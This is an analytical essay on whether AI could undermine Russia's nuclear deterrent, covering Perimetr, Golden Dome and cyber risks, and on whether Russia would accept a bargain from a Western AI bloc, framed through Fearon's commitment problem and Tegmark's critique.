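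American strategists disagree about the value of a strike that destroys only part of an enemy's arsenal. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90 per cent of an enemy's weapons achieves nothing useful. Russia would still have about 180 deployed warheads after losing that share. The US government has long taken the other view, known as damage limitation, that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Lieber and Press are closer to the government's view, since they recommend that the United States improve its ability to hit enemy arsenals. For Moscow, it matters more that the US government and some strategists hold this view than whether they are right.

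### Command, and Perimetr

Three people are thought to hold the briefcases that can authorise a Russian launch: Putin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. According to Kristensen and colleagues, one of the other two has to co-sign Putin's order. An attacker might try to kill or isolate this small group, but nuclear powers prepare for that with backup communications and deep bunkers. Better AI would not reduce the physical protection that depth gives a bunker. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention command bunkers 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

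AI could make the most difference in cyberattacks, which are also the area outsiders know least about. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack Russia's warning systems outright, but he cites Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds flaws in software, as a sign that AI could confuse or delay those systems. Even a short delay would help an attacker whose missiles were already in the air.

The hackers would have to break into some of the best-protected networks in Russia, stay unnoticed, perhaps for years, and trust malicious code they had tested only on a model of the target. If Russia caught them, it could treat the intrusion as preparation for war, and the clause in its doctrine on attacks against nuclear command would apply.

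The Soviet Union built Perimetr, often called the Dead Hand, as a backup in case its leaders were killed. It entered service in 1985. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to trigger retaliation automatically. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, gave a more careful account, which the journalist David Hoffman retells in *The Dead Hand* (2009). The leadership switches Perimetr on during a crisis. The system then monitors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If it detects explosions and the links have failed, authority passes to a few officers in a deep bunker, who can launch rockets that fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

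In this account, people still make the final decision, though in terrible conditions and with very little information. In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said that Perimetr was still on duty. Kristensen and colleagues describe a regiment at Yurya, north-east of Moscow, whose new Sirena-M missiles carry no warheads and seem to be backup transmitters for launch codes. The Bulletin lists three of these missiles, which specialists usually regard as part of Perimetr.

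Perimetr makes killing Russia's leaders much less useful, but it cannot protect the missiles that would receive its orders. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, said in 2018 that Russia had improved the system but would have few missiles left by the time it activated. It is not publicly known whether Russia has added modern AI to Perimetr. The conditions Yarynich described are simple enough for much older computers to check.

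### Golden Dome

In May 2025 President Trump announced Golden Dome, a plan to defend the United States against missiles from any country, including Russia and China. It would use interceptors on the ground and in orbit. Trump put the cost at $175 billion and said the system would be working before he left office in January 2029.

Orbiting interceptors could hit a missile while it is climbing, before it releases its warheads and decoys. But satellites in low orbit move constantly around the Earth, so most would be out of range of any given launch. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that it would take about 950 interceptors to always have one within range of a launch. Ten missiles launched together would require about 9,500. AI can speed up the decision to fire, but it cannot stop satellites from moving out of range.

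AI could help more later in a missile's flight, by distinguishing warheads from decoys. Developers would need good data on Russian decoys to train such a system, but Russia would have strong reasons to hide them or stage misleading displays during missile tests. Sensors are also improving. Press reports that new materials have made the radars of American sea-based defences 35 times as sensitive, so a few ships can protect a much larger area.

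Golden Dome could not stop a full Russian attack. Winter-Levy mentions a price of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might handle North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a defence that stopped nine warheads in ten would let through about six of the 64 on one submarine. But Russia can reasonably worry about an imperfect defence, because an attacker could use it to stop most of the warheads that survived a disarming strike. If ten mobile launchers survived with 30 warheads, the same defence would let through only three.

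Moscow's official response to Golden Dome has been consistent in substance but not in tone. In a joint statement on 8 May 2025, Russia and China called the project "deeply destabilizing" because it ignored the link between offensive and defensive weapons. They also objected to American work on destroying missiles before launch. Two weeks later Peskov called Golden Dome a sovereign matter for the United States and said that events would require new talks on strategic stability. Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits but warned that interceptors in space could end that restraint. Washington rejected the offer, and a State Department official called New START a "bad deal", as Kristensen and colleagues report.

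### Can Russia adapt in time?

Pimpale makes the most ambitious recent case that AI could break deterrence. He argues that a disarming strike has always been possible in principle but far too expensive. If an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile $1 million, the defender runs out of money first. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI might do most of the research and engineering and cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, while a country without such AI would still pay $1 million for a missile.

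Pimpale's own figures suggest the saving might be smaller. At two American rocket companies, research and administration make up between 49 and 69 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to cut production costs by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale answers that engineers do much of the production work too, and that many parts are expensive only because companies make so few of them. That may be right, but companies would still have to pay for welding, fuel and launches.

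Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt. By this test Russia looks weak in some ways and strong in others. Its Sarmat missile, due in 2018, had its second known successful flight only in May 2026. Russia has taken about eight years to get a new missile submarine from keel-laying to delivery, so one begun in 2027 would arrive around 2035, when Pimpale expects the danger. Its aircraft industry delivered two of the four new Tu-160M bombers planned for 2025. If survival depended on building many more of these weapons, Russia would probably fall behind.

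Nets, decoys and more frequent moves are much quicker to adopt. Russia has also built Burevestnik and Poseidon as hedges against missile defence. Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore seem closer to the truth than Pimpale about whether the deterrent will survive the next decade. Their case is weaker if AI improves within months from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They concede that this could change the calculation, although even then an army would need time to build, test and trust the new systems.

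### Why fear alone could matter

Russian fear of a disarming strike is older than modern AI. In 2017 the American analyst Alexander Velez-Green described a debate among Russian military strategists, some of whom wanted a doctrine of striking first because they doubted that Russia could retaliate after an American attack. In *Entanglement*, a Carnegie volume published the same year, the Russian arms-control experts Alexei Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov examined how conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one. Topychkanov wrote about automation in Russia's nuclear forces for a 2019 book on AI and nuclear risk from SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute.

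These are independent specialists, and the General Staff may think differently. Official statements give far more attention to missile defence and precision weapons than to AI. But Kristensen and colleagues say that Russia's leaders have long been convinced that American missile defence will threaten their ability to retaliate. AI would add to this fear, and could do so even if it did not work very well.

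Russia might also be unable to tell how well American AI could find its launchers. It can see a new radar or a launch of interceptors, but Winter-Levy points out that it might not notice if American software suddenly became much better at reading the satellite images Washington already collects. Moscow would have to guess how good the software was, and a cautious general would guess high. Press argues that even people who doubt AI's value for finding launchers accept that it will make their owners less confident.

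Russia's simplest response is to deploy more weapons. It has about 810 strategic warheads in storage, enough to raise the number deployed by 45 per cent. It could arm its bombers within hours or days, but adding warheads to its submarines would take months, and to its land-based missiles years. Such an arms race would be costly but would not by itself make an accident much more likely.

Other precautions are worse, such as letting lower-ranking officers decide to launch. A government that fears losing contact with its forces can do this, but then more people could start a nuclear war by mistake. It can also automate more of the work. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that the states most worried about their second strike are the most likely to accept risky automation. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) likewise expects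 states to take dangerous steps to keep their threats believable. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement. Putin made much the same point with his story about Petrov.

Launching on warning is probably the most dangerous of these choices, because it makes survival depend on a decision made in minutes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a serious false alarm occurs once in ten years and there is a 1 per cent chance that the president believes it and launches. The risk of an accidental war over 30 years is then about 3 per cent. If fear of a disarming strike raises the chance of a launch after a false alarm to 10 per cent, the 30-year risk rises to 26 per cent. Fear alone could therefore make war much more likely, even if American weapons could destroy no more than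 before.

Perimetr may offer some protection against this. Yarynich argued that a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that Russia would still strike back if the attack was real. This works only if the leader trusts Perimetr to survive, and it relies on only three missiles in one regiment at Yurya.

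## Would Russia accept terms from a Western AI bloc?

Russia might accept a narrow bargain with a Western AI bloc, such as sanctions relief and AI chips in return for an end to sabotage. It is much less likely to join the kind of coalition Amodei describes. No offer to Russia on a bloc's behalf is publicly known, so the answer depends on what the two sides could give each other, what one Russian envoy says he wants, and whether Russia could trust a promise from a bloc that was about to become much stronger.

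### What each side could offer

A term is worth less if the side offering it can withdraw it at will, so the table lists how easily each side could break its commitments.

| Possible term | Who would give it | How easily could the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| AI services on foreign servers | The bloc | In minutes |
| Open-weight models | The bloc | Not at all, though they would go out of date |
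| AI accelerators | The bloc | Not once delivered, but new supplies and support could stop |
| Sanctions relief | The bloc | Within weeks |
| Russia's frozen central bank reserves | The bloc, mainly its European members | Not once the money is in Russia |
| A promise to leave Russia's nuclear forces alone | The bloc | At any time, possibly in secret |
| An end to sabotage | Russia | At any time, possibly in secret |
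| Limits on military AI | Russia | At any time, possibly in secret |
| Inspectors in Russian data centres | Russia | By expelling them |
| Cheap electricity and sites for data centres | Russia | By cutting the power or seizing the equipment |

Access to the best American models would be the easiest thing for the bloc to offer and probably the least attractive to the Kremlin, which saw Western suppliers leave Russia in 2022. Putin would prefer to have chips and models on Russian soil. But chips that run a bank's chatbot can also train a drone to recognise tanks, so the bloc would want limits on military use that it could hardly check.

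Amodei's own condition, support for promoting democracy, is harder for Russia to accept than any of these. Putin has ruled for a quarter of a century without serious competition and can't easily agree to it. A bloc that wanted Russia's consent would have to ask for something else, such as restraint abroad.

### Dmitriev's data centres

The clearest Russian offers come from Kirill Dmitriev, Putin's special representative for investment and head of the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a state fund that seeks foreign partners. In October 2025 he said that supplying data centres with cheap power could become a long-term Russian advantage, according to Interfax's *Cheap electricity for data centers could give Russia competitive advantage* (2025). In February 2026 he valued possible Russian-American projects of all kinds at more than $14 trillion. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Envoy Pitches $14 Trillion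 in Potential U.S.-Russia Projects* (2026) reports that the projects depended on a peace agreement in Ukraine and the lifting of sanctions. The sum is several times Russia's annual GDP, so it is better read as promotion than as an estimate.

In October 2026 Dmitriev became more specific. Kommersant reports that he told an energy forum that Russia and the United States had a clear list of joint projects, which might include data centres running on Russian nuclear power, and that they faced "massive resistance" from various sides. Life.ru quotes him describing a "very active dialogue" with the United States that covered joint AI data centres. Business Today's *From diesel to data* (2026) reports that he also hoped work could begin before the war in Ukraine ended, a softer condition than the one he set in February.

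At AI Journey in late November, the head of the Russian Direct Investment Fund (RDIF) claimed to see "interest from our Chinese and even American colleagues" in joint projects, including data centres, according to Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower*. TASS's *RDIF CEO says could see Russia, US, China working together* (2026) reports that on 27 November he imagined Russia, China and the United States sharing a data centre in two to three years, but admitted that this "may seem premature". Fakti.bg's *Russia, China and the US discuss joint data center* (2026) notes that he named no site, capacity, investment or company, and that it was unclear whether the Chinese or US government had officially discussed the idea.

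Business Today reported in October that neither Washington nor American technology companies had verified the scope or viability of the nuclear-powered projects, and no one on the American side has publicly confirmed the November claim since. The closest thing to confirmation is a June remark by Robert Agee, head of the American Chamber of Commerce in Russia, that data centres need cheap electricity and a favourable climate and that Russia has both, according to ABC.AZ's *US Business Sees Potential for Cooperation with Russia* (2026). Agee speaks for companies with business in Russia, not for the US government.

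Dmitriev has reasons to exaggerate. His job is to attract money, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected his network to channel American capital into sectors that Putin's allies dominate. But his claims of a thaw have some basis. The United States agreed to buy more than 300,000 tonnes of Russian diesel, and the Treasury issued a licence for such trade that runs until April 2027. Somebody in Washington may well have listened politely to a pitch about data centres, and Dmitriev could truthfully describe that as interest.

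The projects have a commercial logic, since American developers are short of electricity and Russian ones are short of chips, but the obstacles are larger. Two days before Dmitriev spoke at the energy forum, a drone hit Sberbank's AI hub at Balakovo, which has a nuclear power plant and is therefore the kind of site he was recommending. An American investor would also remember that Russia kept some 400 leased foreign aircraft after the 2022 sanctions and could keep Nvidia chips just as easily.

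Taken at face value, his offers show that part of the Russian elite would like American money and hardware, but not that it wants to join an American camp. A data centre shared with China would be close to the opposite of a Western AI bloc, and at the same conference Dmitriev said that Russia must focus on its own models.

### Why today's offer may not last

Even a generous offer might fail, because the bloc would make it before it had a decisive lead and would have to honour it afterwards. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) is the classic account of this difficulty, which political scientists call a commitment problem. War is wasteful, so two states should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. But nobody can force states to keep a settlement, and a state that grows much stronger will be tempted to demand better terms. Its rival can see this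 coming and may attack while it still has a chance. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war. The rising state can compensate its rival a little each year for a slow shift, but nothing it can give now or credibly promise for later is enough to offset a sudden one.

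Suppose, using invented numbers, that Russia and the bloc dispute a prize worth 1 a year, such as influence over the countries between them. With a discount factor of 0.9, Russia values next year's benefits at 90 per cent of this year's. Holding the whole prize for ever is then worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10, if it starts this year and 9 if it starts next year.

If Russia fights now, it can expect to secure 0.4 a year, minus 0.1 a year in losses from the war. Over ten years that is 0.3 × 10, or 3.0. If it waits, the bloc can give it at most the whole prize this year, worth 1. From next year the bloc will be strong enough to secure 0.95 a year by force and won't settle for less, which leaves Russia at most 0.05 a year for nine years, or 0.45. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.45, so preventive war looks better.

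Yet both sides would prefer a lasting peace in which Russia kept 0.35 a year. That would be worth 3.5 to Russia, and it would leave the bloc with more than the 0.6 a year it could expect from a war, even before subtracting its losses from the fighting. They can't have this peace because the bloc would want to take more as soon as it could. Better diplomacy or fuller information would not help, since in this example each side already understands the other perfectly.

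The result reverses if Russia would lose enough from war. With a yearly loss of *c*, fighting is worth 10 × (0.4 − *c*), which drops below 1.45 once *c* exceeds 0.255. Russia's losses from American nuclear retaliation would be far greater than that, and greater than the entire prize. So a preventive war against the United States would be a terrible choice for Moscow even if it expected the bloc to break every promise.

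Smaller attacks could be worth more to Russia than waiting. If a sabotage campaign held the bloc back enough to secure Russia 0.2 a year, and Russia lost 0.02 a year by it, the campaign would be worth 1.8. But the bloc might retaliate harder than Moscow expected. Fearon points out that a state may have to run a real risk of war to show that it is serious, because anyone can make a verbal threat. This could lead two governments into a nuclear crisis even though neither would ever choose a nuclear war.

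Russia was on the other side of this problem before 1914, when it was the rising power and German leaders feared what it would do in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon suggests that Russian leaders might have wanted to promise restraint there, but the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. He thinks Germany's fear made it much more willing to risk war, but was not enough to cause the First World War.

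*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. In its author's personal judgement, a country that develops superintelligence alone is more than 50 per cent likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, after which other countries could no longer punish it for breaking a treaty. A bloc that was only a year or two ahead would still need customers, minerals and peaceful borders, which would give it reasons to keep its word. The commitment problem is worst if the bloc gains the lead Amodei hopes for, one so large that nobody can resist it.

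The bloc would also find it hard to trust Russia's promises. In 1994 Moscow promised to respect Ukraine's borders in return for Ukraine giving up the Soviet nuclear weapons left there, and later broke that promise.

### Ways to make a promise hold

In the example, the bloc would have to guarantee Russia about 0.22 a year after the balance shifts, because 1 + 0.22 × 9 is about 3. Early benefits are not enough. If the bloc gave Russia the whole prize for three years before pulling ahead, Russia would face the same choice between 3.0 and 1.45 in the third year, with the earlier benefits already used up. The benefits have to continue after the shift, and the bloc must be unable to take them back.

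Few of the terms in the table pass that test. Returned central bank reserves and open-weight models would pass, and chips would for several years, until they wore out or became obsolete. Fearon observes that a rising state can have a reason to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, and that the great powers of earlier centuries sometimes let a rival gain territory to match their own gains. A bloc could similarly share compute to reassure Moscow. But every accelerator it gave Russia would reduce the lead the entente depends on, and some would end up in weapons.

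Verification makes war through miscalculation less likely, because inspectors can establish whether a data centre is training a forbidden model, but it cannot stop a government from changing its mind later. Inspections might even make matters worse, as the LessWrong essay concedes, if they showed that the rival's AI was better than anyone had feared. Still, Russia has accepted intrusive inspection when it was mutual. New START allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year, and Trump has called for "a new, improved and modernized" treaty that would include China, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*. Mutual inspection of AI would be harder to arrange, since American companies would be reluctant to show their most valuable secrets to Russian officials.

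Third states could act as guarantors, much as third parties enforce agreements within a country. Powell compares this to a contract dispute, where arbitration saves both parties money, but only if the arbitrator's decision is binding. China is the only state that might be strong enough to bind an American-led bloc, but it would also be the bloc's main rival. Russia would still risk less by accepting the bloc's promises if it could buy Chinese accelerators whenever the bloc cut it off, though China is not known to have supplied many so far. A neutral state such as the United Arab Emirates, where American, Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in November, could host a shared data centre, but its own access to Nvidia's chips depends on Washington.

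The most promising remedy is to leave Russia's nuclear deterrent intact. In the example, the bloc's promise is not credible because the bloc could soon secure 0.95 a year by force. If Russia's arsenal kept that figure below about 0.78, the bloc could credibly leave Russia at least 0.22, and Russia would do better to wait. This is also the only guarantee Russia could largely enforce by itself. Moscow could also count warheads and orbiting interceptors, so it could learn something about American intentions from limits on them. Golden Dome, the planned American missile defense system, suggests that the United States is moving away from such limits.

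For the same reason, the bloc would be unwise to demand deep cuts in Russia's arsenal as a condition of admission. Fearon describes how Finland fought a war in 1939 rather than give Stalin a few tiny islands, largely because it expected him to use them to press for more. Russian generals would probably expect the bloc to take similar advantage if they gave up warheads.

### The case for the entente, and Tegmark's reply

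Supporters of the entente can answer that a large enough lead removes the bargaining problem. If a country outside the bloc gets 0.05 a year and one inside gets 0.2, joining is the best choice whatever the holdout thinks of the bloc's motives. The bloc would also have a strong reason to treat its early members well, because cheating them would frighten away later ones. West Germany and Japan did very well out of joining an American-led order after 1945, although the United States could have left them poor.

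This argument works well for a small country but less well for Russia. The bloc would care less about its reputation as fewer holdouts remained to impress, and Russia would probably be among the last. West Germany and Japan joined after defeat and occupation had replaced their governments, which is what the Kremlin most wants to avoid. The argument also assumes that the bloc already has its lead. Before then, Russia would have more reason to interfere the bigger it expected the lead to be.

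Other critics distrust the people who would hold the lead. Current Affairs objects that Amodei is helping to give enormous power to a military under a president who, it says, "just invaded one sovereign country". A Russian official might raise the same objection, though less sincerely.

Tegmark rejects the plan because he thinks companies are closer to building artificial general intelligence than to knowing how to control it. He argues that if the West races, China will too, and both will neglect safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an arms race, everyone loses if anyone reaches the finish. Nobody would then be able to offer Russia a share of the benefits or break a promise to it.

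His alternative is "tool AI", meaning controllable systems built for particular purposes, from driving cars to designing medicines. Each country would set safety standards for its own AI industry, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and developers of general intelligence would have to prove their systems safe before going ahead. Once the United States and China had both set such standards, they could press everyone else to follow.

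Tegmark's disagreement with Amodei depends on how likely they think two disasters are, losing control of AI and permanent authoritarian rule. A commenter on Tegmark's essay suggested that the main question is which danger is greater. Tegmark doesn't give a probability for either, and his claim that a Western race "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one is hard to test, since China might race anyway. His claim that Amodei accepts the danger of losing control but expects to avoid it is better supported.

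Tegmark's plan has one clear advantage for Russia. If nobody builds superintelligence, the balance of power is less likely to shift suddenly, and Powell's condition for war is harder to meet. But the plan doesn't remove the fear of a Western lead. Tegmark counts today's military AI as tool AI, so the bloc could keep improving its drones and its search for Russian launchers. Russia would also still be given terms set by others, in this case by Washington and Beijing together.

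### Could the bloc make a joint offer?

The United States would need European consent to offer Russia any serious bargain. Most of the frozen reserves are in Europe, which also has its own sanctions, and ASML's machines are Dutch.

A joint Western offer to Moscow looks unlikely for now. Trump's trip to Asia in November raised fresh questions among American allies about how close he was getting to Xi and Putin, according to The Korea Times. The Straits Times reports fears that the three men would make decisions about Ukraine without Kyiv or Europe, and that relations between the United States and Ukraine seemed to have collapsed. SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, had intermittently slowed the military satellite service that Ukrainian drones relied on. These quarrels are only indirect evidence about cooperation on AI, but they concern the war and Russia itself, issues that a joint offer would have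 to settle.

American policy is also unsteady, even apart from Europe. In September, Trump signed a law that threatened tariffs of up to 100 per cent on major buyers of Russian energy, but by late October he had waived its main penalties. A Russian negotiator could conclude that American terms can improve quickly, and that the next president or Congress could worsen them just as quickly.

Western disunity gives Moscow a reason to deal with Washington separately, as Dmitriev has been trying to do. It does much less to prevent an American lead, because the largest data centres and most of the leading Western models are already in the United States. The Netherlands has restricted exports of chipmaking machines despite its other disagreements with Washington. Western countries could therefore keep chips from Russia even while they are too divided to offer it anything in return.
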